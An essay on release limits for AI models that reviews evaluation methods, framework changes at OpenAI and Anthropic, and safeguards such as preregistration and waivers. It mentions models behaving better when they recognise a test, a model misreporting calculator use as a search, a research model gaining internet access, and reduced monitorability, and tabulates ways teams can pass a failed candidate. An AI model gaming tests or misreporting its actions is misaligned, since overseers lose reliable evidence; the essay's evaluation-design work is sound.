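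Results can also change when the developer revises its tests. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its update had lost 0.8 points on extremism. The November report on GPT-5.1 includes new scores for the same two versions:

| Category | October report, August → October version | November report, same versions |
|---|---|---|
| Extremism | 0.933 → 0.925 | 0.922 → 0.978 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 → 0.976 | 0.688 → 0.986 |
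| Mental health | 0.273 → 0.926 | 0.251 → 0.944 |

The loss on extremism had become a gain of 5.6 points. A half-point margin would therefore have blocked the update on the October scores and allowed it on the November ones. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, which could come from new prompts, a new grader or chance. In his blog post *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum*, named after OpenAI's document, Willison complains of "vanishingly little detail" about what the benchmark tests. The two large gains appear in both reports, so only the case against the update depends on which report is right.

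A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this has already influenced alignment test results. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real use, it labeled as tests at least 98.9% of the conversations from each group of traditional tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. If models behave better when they notice a test, a candidate that notices tests more often could pass more of them without being safer. This is probably a smaller problem for OpenAI's stored prompts on harms such as extremism, which come from real conversations, than for invented tasks with an obvious exam format.

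### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method avoids some of these problems. OpenAI takes a random sample of recent conversations with the incumbent, removes the last answer from each and has the candidate write a new one. A grader then identifies the new answers that break a policy, and their share is the forecast for live use. OpenAI also searches the new answers for kinds of misbehavior it hasn't seen before. After launch, it runs the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compares the result with the forecast.

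Williams and colleagues tested this on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. Their data also allow a direct check of the link that a regression budget depends on. They compared nine harm categories across three updates, giving 27 changes in the live violation rate. The table shows how often that rate rose after each kind of forecast.

| Forecast | Based on hard stored prompts | Based on simulation |
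|---|---|---|
| Worse | Live rate rose in 9 of 14 | Live rate rose in 9 of 11 |
| Better | Live rate rose in 3 of 10 | Live rate rose in 5 of 16 |
| No change | Live rate rose in 2 of 3 | – |

A loss on the hard prompts is therefore only weak evidence of more harm in use. The live rate rose in 14 of the 27 cases (52%), compared with 64% of the cases with a loss on the hard prompts. With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance. In the 13 cases where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the hard prompts gave the right direction in seven and the simulation in 12. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were on extremism, where every model passed every prompt while the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 2.5.

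Forecasting the size of a change is harder. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 might be 15 or 6.7. Some errors were much larger. For GPT-5.4, the simulation forecast 10.6 emotional reliance violations per 100,000 answers, but the live rate was 32.1. The largest error, a factor of 21, was for a behavior called calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search.

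For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. Its estimate was closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories. It did better among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it was closer in 8. These large changes matter most to a release gate, but the developer doesn't know beforehand which categories will have them.

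Much of the error may be fixable. To find its source, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite answers in its own conversations, which should have reproduced its live rates. Most of the largest errors appeared there too, so they came from differences between the simulation and the real product, not from changes in what users asked. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, which is still too large for checking a limit that allows the violation rate to rise by at most 25%.

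The method has other limits. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. The main experiments left out business customers and conversations with file attachments. Because the candidate writes only one answer, the simulation can't show how a user would respond over the next hour, which matters for emotional reliance and for the kind of loss that Sol showed. OpenAI tried simulating several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement, but a problem confined to a few long conversations might not have affected those results much.

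OpenAI used the method before it released an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) forecasts 40% more violations on sexual content than with GPT-5.5, a rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers, although the score on hard sexual prompts had barely changed. On gore, the pass rate on hard prompts fell from 0.800 to 0.708, but the simulation showed no significant change. A strict budget would have blocked the model in either case, over gore if it was based on hard prompts and over sexual content if it was based on the simulation. OpenAI judged that the forecast increase didn't materially change the model's overall risk.

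The company couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed the simulation since making them. Its August report on Sol has no section on simulation forecasts, though one might have helped explain why test scores and live use disagreed on self-harm.

### What to settle before the results arrive

A developer with several kinds of evidence can usually find one that supports a release, unless it has already specified in its budget which kind takes priority. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026), a study of customer service agents at the financial company Nubank, uses simulated conversations to reject bad candidates before customers meet them, then uses live results to decide what to deploy. This makes sense for common problems such as a failed request, which show up quickly in a trial and do limited damage. But for self-harm, a live trial may need hundreds of thousands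 of conversations, and failures during it hurt people.

For severe harms, it seems better to let an offline failure block the release unless the live data pass a non-inferiority test of their own. Seeing no increase in harm shouldn't be enough, because that doesn't rule one out. Suppose the budget requires the trial to rule out a doubling of a harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations. If the two versions are really equal, this takes about 250,000 conversations per version for 80% power. Ruling out a 25% rise would take about 2.5 million per version. A company too small to collect that much data would have to accept the offline result or repair the model.

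The budget also has to define the live measurement. It should specify the grader, the kinds of conversation that count, and whether safeguards are on. The measurement should count violations instead of signs that users are pleased, since users in the GPT-4o trial liked the sycophantic model. A failure in the live data should block a release even if results on the stored prompts look fine, because those prompts missed several large increases in the OpenAI study.

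OpenAI has given priority to each kind of evidence at different times. In August, it released Sol despite the loss in simulated conversations. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that in September it canceled GPT-6.1 Astra after the model regressed in two areas in internal tests. Both decisions may have been right, since deception by a model that acts on its own is a different problem from bad answers in a chat. A rule written in advance could treat the two problems differently.

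Williams and colleagues found that a category's violation rate often varied more from week to week under the same model than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain part of this. If self-harm violations rise in the month after a launch, the new model may not be the cause. The rate could also stay level even though the new model behaves worse, because it would have fallen that month under the old one. The developer can separate these effects by keeping a random group of users on the old model for a few weeks and comparing both groups over the same days.

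## Do limits hold when they would delay a launch?

After choosing its margins and planning its measurements, a developer still has to accept the result when it blocks a launch. It can instead override the result openly by signing a waiver, or change the measurement so that the same model passes without anyone admitting to raising a limit.

### Seven ways to pass a failed candidate

The invented company in the first section blocked its candidate because the pass rate on emotional reliance fell from 88.0% to 85.5%, a loss of 2.5 points against a margin of 2. Suppose it ran both versions on 1,000 prompts and simply compared the measured loss with the margin. The team could still get this model released in any of these ways:

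| Method | What the team does | New result |
|---|---|---|
| Change the baseline | Compares the candidate with an older version that scored 87.2% | Loss of 1.7 points |
| Regrade | Rechecks the candidate's 145 failures but not the incumbent's 120, and overturns six | Loss of 1.9 points |
| Rerun until it passes | Runs the candidate three more times and reports the best score, 86.1% | Loss of 1.9 points |
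| Merge categories | Combines emotional reliance with an equally large self-harm set, which improved by 6 points | Gain of 1.75 points |
| Call the loss insignificant | Uses only 200 of the prompts, which gives a standard error of about 3.4 points | No significant loss |
| Credit a new safeguard | Adds a filter that stops one bad answer in ten, and counts it only for the candidate | Loss of about 1 point |
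| Redefine the limit | Replaces the 2-point margin with a rule that violations may rise by up to 25% | Rise of 21% |

The model is equally bad in every row, except that the filter helps somewhat. But the filter would also help the incumbent, and with it on both versions, the new model is still 2.25 points worse, which exceeds the margin.

A proper non-inferiority test makes some of these tricks harder, but it doesn't stop a team from repeating the test. If the team runs it ten times with fresh prompts, a candidate whose true loss equals the margin has a 40% chance of passing at least once.

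All seven methods also have honest uses. Graders make mistakes, old tests become too easy, and a ratio can be a better limit than a margin in points. A team under pressure can therefore get around a limit without lying, by looking harder for problems with a test when the update fails it than when it passes.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports several choices of this kind. Some scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI originally launched. The company dropped two security tests because recent models scored nearly perfectly on them. After the release, it corrected Astra's scores on a health test it had set up wrongly, and it updated some of its alignment tests. It also dismissed a lower score on hateful images as not statistically significant. None of this is evidence that OpenAI loosened a limit, and readers know about these choices only because OpenAI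 disclosed them. But a single release evidently involves many such choices, and each could change a close result.

### Changes to OpenAI's framework

The best-documented changes are to policies on catastrophic risk, which specify the safeguards a company needs once a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon. Their limits are based on dangerous abilities rather than falling pass rates, but they can also delay a launch. METR compared 12 such policies in December 2025 and found that nine included conditions for halting deployment and all 12 provided for their own revision.

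The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements because of what a rival does. The clause applies if another developer releases a system with "High" or "Critical" capability, the framework's two danger levels, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It may then adjust its own safeguards in that area, but only if it

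- judges that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's and shares information to back this up.

A company that met these conditions would be loosening its limits openly. The weak point is that OpenAI assesses the risk itself. Once a dangerous model is available without safeguards, one more model may seem to add little risk, and the more careless a rival is, the easier it is to be more careful than that rival. The clause only permits OpenAI to loosen its limits and doesn't show that it has done so.

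In the same version, OpenAI shortened the list of risks it tracks most closely. It removed persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological risks to a list for further research. OpenAI published both changes with its reasons, including that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. Removing a category from a regression budget would have a larger effect than widening its margin, because the model could then get worse in that category by any amount.

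For models at the Critical level, the framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. In August 2026 it was rewriting the document, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and the company began releasing the model two days later.

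OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and paused internal work that didn't comply with them. It followed the halt rule if it specified the Critical standard before continuing development, but it redefined the limit if it wrote the standard to fit the safeguards it already had. An outsider would need a dated copy of the standard to tell which happened.

### Anthropic drops its commitment to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a larger change. Its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Version 3.0, published on February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Some of the strictest requirements, such as protecting a model from theft by hostile states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised regular risk reports and a public list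 of safety goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments.

Anthropic (2026) gives three reasons for easing its safety restrictions. First, the thresholds proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A lengthy laboratory trial didn't settle the matter, and by the time such studies end, stronger models exist. Second, governments had turned toward competitiveness and growth instead of safety rules. Third, a company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

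Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have required a pause or slowdown. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls as a result. Still, this is unusually direct testimony that when a limit would delay a launch, the people judging whether a model has crossed it can come under pressure to say it hasn't.

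One threshold came close to being tested. Anthropic's old policy required a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of misalignment if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher there. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote in its policy change log that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), explain that the remaining threshold is the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one, and that Anthropic no longer commits to producing the written case.

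The Opus 4.6 results probably didn't cause the change, although the timing looks bad. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, says staff were discussing a policy of this kind by January 2025. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, although it had decided that the old threshold didn't require one.

The log also records smaller changes. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its next security standard had to stop, and put that standard into effect the same month. Karnofsky argues that stopping such insiders would have been unrealistic in the time available. In 2024, Anthropic finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, then extended the testing interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Both explanations may be right, but a company that moved a limit because it couldn't meet it would probably give similar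 ones.

### What the critics object to

Many critics don't want Anthropic to go back to the old policy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that it is better to abandon a promise openly than to change it silently just before a release. The complaint is that people had relied on the promise. Mowshowitz quotes Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the company, who says Anthropic employees told people on more than a dozen occasions that the policy was binding. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and supports dropping it, but thinks Anthropic should be held accountable for making the promise.

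Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh objects that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions are unfavorable. Chris Painter of METR worries that under its replacement, with no clear threshold that stops development, danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Thomas concedes that Anthropic's early statements made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be, and calls this poor judgment.

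The commitment always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In the first version, Anthropic might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second, it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Williams and Freund had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and on balance they prefer an honest policy to one the company wouldn't follow. But they worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

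So both sides accept that this limit didn't hold, and disagree mainly about what Anthropic owes the people who believed in it. But the case is weaker evidence about regression budgets than it might seem, because meeting the highest requirements could have meant pausing for years, while a candidate that fails a 2-point margin on emotional reliance may need only a few more weeks of training. Karnofsky thinks targets work best when they are ambitious but achievable, and credits the old policy with making Claude much harder to trick into helping with chemical and biological weapons. The company met that goal through work from many departments.

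Karnofsky also doubted that any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of such a policy. OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, and says this put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). But it paused because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. This shows that a company may stop after an alarming incident, which is easier to justify to colleagues and investors than stopping because a score is half a point too low.

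### Less testing, and a limit without a number

A company can also weaken a limit by testing less. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* (2025) mentions reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, who led this work at OpenAI, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". The article doesn't say how much time OpenAI cut or which tests the cuts affected.

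Whether shorter testing loosens a limit depends on the release rule. Using fewer prompts makes a no-detected-harm rule easier to pass, even though the margin hasn't changed, but makes a non-inferiority test harder to pass. Automation could allow more prompts in less time, but it can't replace the hours people spend talking with a model. In the GPT-4o launch, only people noticed that something seemed wrong.

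In September 2026, OpenAI announced something very close to a regression budget. It had found that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor for signs of misbehavior than its predecessor's. It released the model but said it would "not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" without new ways to show that the model's good behavior carries over to new situations. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the full sentence.

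This is a budget because it commits OpenAI to limiting how much a named property may worsen from one model to the next. But OpenAI doesn't seem to have published a number, and Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that the company didn't explain how it might define the limit. OpenAI later proposed that AI companies adopt shared safety checks, starting with monitoring. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports that, as of December 1, this proposal also left the threshold undecided.

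The promise sets no number, so OpenAI can measure the next model first and then decide whether the loss is too large. The word "further" also makes Astra the baseline, so the loss that prompted the promise doesn't count. Unless OpenAI says in advance what would qualify as a new way to show good behavior, that exception could excuse a loss of any size. The promise still has some value, because outsiders can now ask what the limit is each time OpenAI releases a model.

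### What is known about limits on single categories

All these changes were public, and most of them concern catastrophic risks, so they don't show whether developers quietly loosen limits on categories such as self-harm or extremism. There is little public evidence on that. OpenAI publishes pass rates by category but not how far each may fall, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has changed a limit. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6 Sol despite a significant decline on simulated self-harm conversations, and it had published no limit on such a decline.

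This lack of evidence supports neither side, because developers may keep strictly to internal limits they never publish, or they may adjust them at every launch. The best available evidence comes from fields where people wrote down a plan and someone later compared it with what they did.

### Outcome switching in medical trials

Before a medical trial starts, researchers are supposed to register the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths or heart attacks within a year. Reporting different outcomes without saying so is called outcome switching. It resembles a developer replacing a failed test with one the model passed.

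*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks, comparing the outcomes in each report with those in the registry entry or the plan written before the trial. Of 67 trials, 58 had discrepancies that called for a correction. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their primary outcomes, which are the main measures of success, and 55% of their secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes each without declaring them as new.

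The team wrote to the journals about all 58 trials. The journals published only 23 of the letters, after a median delay of 99 days, even though all five had endorsed reporting rules that require researchers to disclose such changes. So publishing a plan isn't enough to enforce it, even when a checker points out departures from it.

We can't infer from these numbers how often AI developers would do the same. Goldacre and colleagues counted undeclared changes whether or not they made the treatment look better, so some were probably careless or harmless. On the other hand, medical researchers knew that anyone could look up their plans, while a developer that keeps its limits private doesn't face that check.

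*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) gives an idea of how much difference a public plan might make. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the same US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, only 2 (8%) did.

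The researchers had registered all the later trials in advance and none of the earlier ones. In 12 of the later trials, they found a significant benefit on a measure of heart health other than the primary outcome. If they could have chosen the primary outcome afterwards, they might have presented many of those trials as successes.

Registration may not explain the whole drop. Kaplan and Irvin compared two periods rather than running an experiment, and ordinary heart care improved over the same decades, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit. They checked whether industry funding or the choice of a placebo or an active treatment as the comparison could explain the change, and neither did. The finding makes it plausible that freedom to choose the measure afterwards produces many false successes. A chatbot developer with 13 categories, several graders and both stored and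 live data has plenty of measures to choose from.

### The Challenger launch

The medical studies compare plans with reports but can't show how people talk themselves into a change. Vaughan (1996) reconstructs that process in *The Challenger Launch Decision*, using interviews and NASA's documents. The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the booster rockets because its rubber O-rings didn't seal properly in the cold.

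The design didn't allow for any damage to these seals. After the second shuttle flight, in 1981, engineers found that hot gas had eroded one. They concluded from tests that a seal could lose even more material and still work, so they accepted the damage. Later flights brought more damage, and each time the engineers found reasons to extend what they considered acceptable. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance. Each safe return seemed to confirm the previous decision, although it showed only that the seals had held that time.

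In 1985, NASA placed a formal constraint on shuttle launches because of problems with the booster seals. It then waived the constraint for every flight that followed, including Challenger's last. A regression budget could fail in the same way if a company waived its limit on extremism at every release and treated the absence of a scandal as proof that the regression was harmless.

The evening before the space shuttle Challenger launched, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F, the seal temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and one objected to being given a new launch criterion the night before a launch. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers, and the shuttle lifted off at an air temperature of 36°F.

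This exchange supports setting limits early. The engineers had no agreed temperature limit for the joint, so they had to justify one in a few hours, with incomplete data, to people who wanted to launch. The managers could treat launching as the default and demand proof of danger, which is the reasoning behind a no-detected-harm rule.

Vaughan argues that managers mostly followed NASA's procedures and documented their decisions, contrary to the popular view that they knowingly broke the rules to keep to the schedule. If she is right, honest staff and good records are not enough to keep a limit in place. But Challenger is a single case, studied because it ended in disaster, so we can't tell from it how often engineers accept a similar deviation and turn out to be right. A developer can also withdraw a bad chatbot within days, so one mistaken waiver usually matters less than it did at NASA.

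### When the limit was wrong

People who revise their limits can argue, with good reason, that early limits are often wrong. According to Axios, most of OpenAI's framework dated from 2023, when many of the dangers it covered were still theoretical. Anthropic wrote its first policy when language models were essentially chat programs, and the policy's thresholds later proved too vague to settle whether a model had crossed them. A company that sticks to a bad limit can waste its safety staff's time on the wrong problem. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's focus on preventing theft of its models led it to neglect more ordinary security work.

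A rule against changing tests can make a company less safe, because sometimes the tests need to be stricter. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long tasks that failed during limited use by staff, in new ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and improved the model and its monitoring before restoring limited access.

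Regrading can also correct a mistake. OpenAI's October 2025 update seemed worse on extremism than its predecessor until a second report showed an improvement. If the second result was accurate, a company that refused to regrade would have kept the older, worse model in service because of a faulty measurement.

Karnofsky wants it to be "hard to change good policies for bad reasons", without making every change hard. But people under pressure to launch are poor judges of their own reasons, so it helps to ask whether a change applies to the candidate that has just failed or only to later ones. For example, a candidate might exceed a company's 2-point margin on emotional reliance by half a point, and the company might then decide that the margin should have been 3. It may well be right, and it can use the new margin for the next release. To release the failed candidate, though, it needs a waiver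 signed by someone who takes responsibility for the extra half point.

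## How a written release plan can resist quiet changes

The invented company's team could get a failed candidate released because the company had fixed its margins but not the baseline, the prompts or the grader. A release plan is a dated document that fixes all four before anyone tests the candidate.

### A plan for three categories

Suppose the company is preparing its next update and tolerates a loss of 0.5 points on self-harm, 2 points on emotional reliance and 4 points on harassment. Its plan might look like this:

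| Item | What the company fixes | Quiet change this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An exact copy of the version now in use, with the same safeguards on both versions | Comparing with a weaker old version, or crediting a new filter only to the candidate |
| Categories and margins | Self-harm 0.5, emotional reliance 2, harassment 4, each tested separately | Merging categories or redefining a limit |
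| Prompts | 15,800, 990 and 250 fresh prompts, which each version answers once | Testing on fewer prompts |
| Grader | One frozen model and policy text; specialists check a random sample of its verdicts on each version | Rechecking only the candidate's failures |
| Test | A paired non-inferiority test in every category, with a 5% risk of error | Treating "no significant loss" as a pass |
| Attempts | One | Rerunning the test until the candidate passes |
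| Conflicting evidence | An offline failure blocks release unless a live trial passes its own non-inferiority test; a failure in the live trial always blocks | Picking whichever result looks better |
| Decision | The head of testing declares a pass or a failure, reviewers can veto a pass, and only the chief executive can sign a waiver | Letting the product team approve its own model |
| After a failure | Users keep the incumbent, and the company logs the result | Forgetting the failed attempt |

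The numbers of prompts come from the formula for paired tests, under the assumptions that the candidate is exactly as safe as the incumbent and that the two versions' results differ on 4% of prompts. The company wants such a candidate to pass all three tests at least 80% of the time, so it accepts a 20% risk of wrongly blocking it and gives each category a third of that risk. Zhang and colleagues divide the risk the same way, which works however closely the categories' results are related.

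The self-harm test uses about 93% of the 17,000 prompts, so splitting the risk equally among the three tests requires more prompts than necessary. If the company allows an 18% risk of wrongly failing an unchanged model on self-harm and 1% on each of the other two tests, it needs about 10,500 prompts for self-harm and 1,580 and 390 for the others. That is 27% fewer in total, and an unchanged model still passes all three tests at least 80% of the time.

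### When the company can't afford the test

Even 10,500 self-harm prompts may be far more than the company's specialists can write or check. Suppose they can manage 4,000.

The simplest answer is a wider margin. With 4,000 prompts and the equal split, the company can test a margin of 1 point. It should record both the half-point margin it wanted and the 1-point margin it can test. Otherwise someone may later cite the 1-point margin as the company's view of how much extra harm is acceptable, when it only reflected the testing budget.

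The company could also keep the half-point margin and train a better candidate. If the candidate is truly half a point better than the incumbent on self-harm, it is a full point away from the margin, and 4,000 prompts are enough. If it is only as safe as the incumbent, it will pass the self-harm test about 47% of the time.

Some kinds of behavior allow a more sensitive test. In *Pay Only for Disagreement*, Balachandran (2026) has people judge only the cases where two versions give different answers, because identical answers can't make one version worse than the other. If the versions disagree on just 0.4% of cases, accuracy can't have fallen by more than 0.4 points, and no human judgments are needed to establish that. Balachandran replayed more than 14,000 such tests on 785 pairs of old and new models. When human judgments were needed, the method took a median of 327, compared with 2,906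 when people judged cases without regard to disagreement. The company can also check the results as often as it likes and stop when they are clear, which would invalidate an ordinary test.

The guarantee doesn't cover open-ended answers scored by a judge, and two chatbots rarely write the same reply. The company could still use the method for a yes-or-no decision within a category, such as whether the model shows a crisis helpline number.

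The last option is a staged release, in which the company gives the candidate to a small share of users and expands access only if the results are good. The plan has to fix in advance the size of each stage and the result that would stop the expansion. For example, the candidate might first have to pass the 1-point test on 4,000 prompts, and then a live trial with 250,000 conversations per version. That trial could rule out a doubling of a harm that occurs in 1 of 10,000 conversations. But if the rate has doubled, the trial produces about 25 extra harmful answers. Such a trial seems hard to justify when the harm is self-harm, unless keeping the incumbent would also hurt people.

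A forecast made before the trial can reduce that cost. The company could use simulated conversations to predict violation rates, record the predictions in the plan, and cancel the trial if they are too high.

### Registration

A plan is little use if the team can rewrite it after seeing the scores. The usual protection is registration, which means filing a copy with a date that the company can't alter. A company that wants to keep its plan private can instead file a hash, a short code computed from the document that changes if a single character does. If the company later shows the plan to an auditor, the auditor can compute the hash again and check that it matches the one on file.

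A developer under pressure to launch should file the hash of its release plan with someone else, so that evidence of when the plan was written doesn't depend on the developer's own records. Sunaryono hashed the plan for each BRIDGE experiment before running it but didn't use an outside registry, so only the project's own timestamps show that the plans came first.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), which examines how the software around a model affects its safety scores, calls registration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Its researchers registered 29 kinds of analytical choice in advance, including a 2-point margin within which they would treat two setups as equivalent. They found that the choice of scoring method could create an apparent effect or reverse it.

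OpenAI's study of simulated deployment is an exception, and it shows what registration can and can't do. Before GPT-5.4 was released, Williams and colleagues filed their forecasts for the model on the Open Science Framework, a public registry, on March 6, 2026. They then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. After looking, they found and corrected two errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with, although each correction made their method look worse.

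One of their hypotheses was that simulation predicts live violation rates better than hard stored prompts do. The *p*-value was 0.135 with the March forecasts, 0.006 with the April ones and 0.047 after the corrections. All the changes had good reasons, but they moved the *p*-value below the usual 0.05 threshold and then almost back up to it. The researchers report all three results, which lets readers see this, and warn against treating the last one as confirmation.

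The earlier a developer registers its plan, the less it can fit the plan to a particular model. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) describes a protocol that researchers registered on March 25, 2026, and then applied to six models released after that date. A developer could register its margins before it trains the candidate. It can still add a stricter test later if people discover a new kind of failure.

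It also helps to write down in advance what will happen after a failure. In *Located but Not Releasable* (2026), researchers prepared the wording of their conclusion for every outcome and never lowered a threshold after seeing data. All three of their early tests failed, and each time they followed the plan they had written for that case. A company could draft in advance the message telling its staff and customers that the launch is off, which would make it less awkward to send.

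### Sealed prompts, a custodian and limited retries

A team that has seen the test prompts can train on them, deliberately or by accident. The company should seal the prompts and give them to a custodian outside the product team. The custodian also keeps the frozen grader, runs both versions once and records the result. When specialists check the grader's verdicts, the custodian hides which version wrote each answer so they can't judge the candidate more leniently.

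The custodian shouldn't depend on the launch for a bonus or a promotion. An outside evaluator would be more independent than an employee, but would need access to an unreleased model and perhaps to users' conversations. A company that can't arrange this could at least have the custodian report to someone who doesn't run the product.

Prompts lose their value once the team has seen the results on them. *Aegix Pulse* (2026), which describes a system for writing personalized content, applies this rule to its own tests. If a revealed test set is used to tune a later version, the new score on that set does not count as independent evidence. The paper also limits how many times the system can be modified and keeps every failed attempt on record.

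The limit on attempts matters even when each attempt uses fresh prompts. If the company repairs a failed candidate and tests it again at the 5% level, its total risk of releasing a bad model approaches 10%. It could instead plan for two attempts from the start and accept a 2.5% risk in each, but the self-harm test would then need about 19,200 prompts per attempt instead of 15,800. The company should also report how many attempts it made, since a pass on the fourth attempt is weaker evidence than a pass on the first.

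### Waivers

A company sometimes has good reason to release a candidate that failed its test. OpenAI would have been in this position in October 2025 if it had set a half-point margin on extremism. A waiver lets the company release the candidate without changing the test or pretending that the candidate passed.

A signature on the waiver makes one person answerable for the decision. That person must also give a reason, such as a specific gain that outweighs the loss, so that others can later check whether the gain was real. Publishing the waiver lets outsiders see how often the company makes exceptions. The waiver should expire, for example after 90 days, and by then the company must have repaired the loss, returned to the old version or signed a new waiver.

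Giving a waiver an expiry date probably isn't enough, because renewals can become routine, as they did with NASA's booster seals. A renewal should therefore require new evidence and a more senior signature than the original waiver. A lack of problems so far shouldn't count as evidence unless the company has looked for harm with a test able to find it.

The waiver also shouldn't lower the baseline. Suppose the company signs a waiver for a candidate whose pass rate on emotional reliance fell from 88.0% to 85.5%. If that candidate becomes the new baseline, the next update's pass rate can fall to 83.5% without another waiver. If the company keeps comparing with the old version, the next update has to reach at least 86.0%, which makes up part of the loss the company excused.

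### One missing answer

A small case from November 2026 shows why a company sometimes has to correct a rule after seeing a result. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026) describe in *Enmo Safety* a set of instructions and filters that wraps around a chatbot and improves itself. In each round, a language model proposes one change. The program keeps it only if, on a separate set of prompts, unsafe answers don't become more common, needless refusals don't rise noticeably, and at least one of the two falls.

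The program rejected one early proposal because a platform error had left one answer out of the new version's results. The new version therefore had 1 unsafe answer out of 89 (1.12%), which the program counted as a rise from the old version's 1 out of 90 (1.11%). The researchers changed the rule to compare only prompts that both versions had answered, then tested the proposal again. The program accepted it because needless refusals had fallen from 33.3% to 26.7%. The project's log contains both decisions.

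According to the previous section, a company shouldn't use a new margin to release the candidate that has just failed the old one. Khan and colleagues did apply their new rule to a rejected proposal, but the correction still seems legitimate because they were fixing an error in the old rule, not deciding to tolerate more harm. The old rule was supposed to detect an increase in unsafe answers, and it had indicated one when their number hadn't changed.

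A company in this position should be able to describe the fault without mentioning who benefits from fixing it, and should apply the fix to every other candidate the fault affected, including those that had passed. It should also ask why the data are missing. If the new version's answer was missing because a filter had blocked something dangerous, dropping the prompt would have hidden a failure. The safest fix would have been to run the prompt again, which requires no new rule.

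In a harder case from the same project, the program later rejected a redesign because unsafe answers from one of the two models rose from two to three. On 290 previously unused prompts, the redesign then produced no unsafe answers with the other model, fewer than any alternative. The rule had worked as written, but Khan and colleagues suspected that it was too strict for such small test sets. They still did not approve the redesign, because doing so would take another set of unseen prompts.

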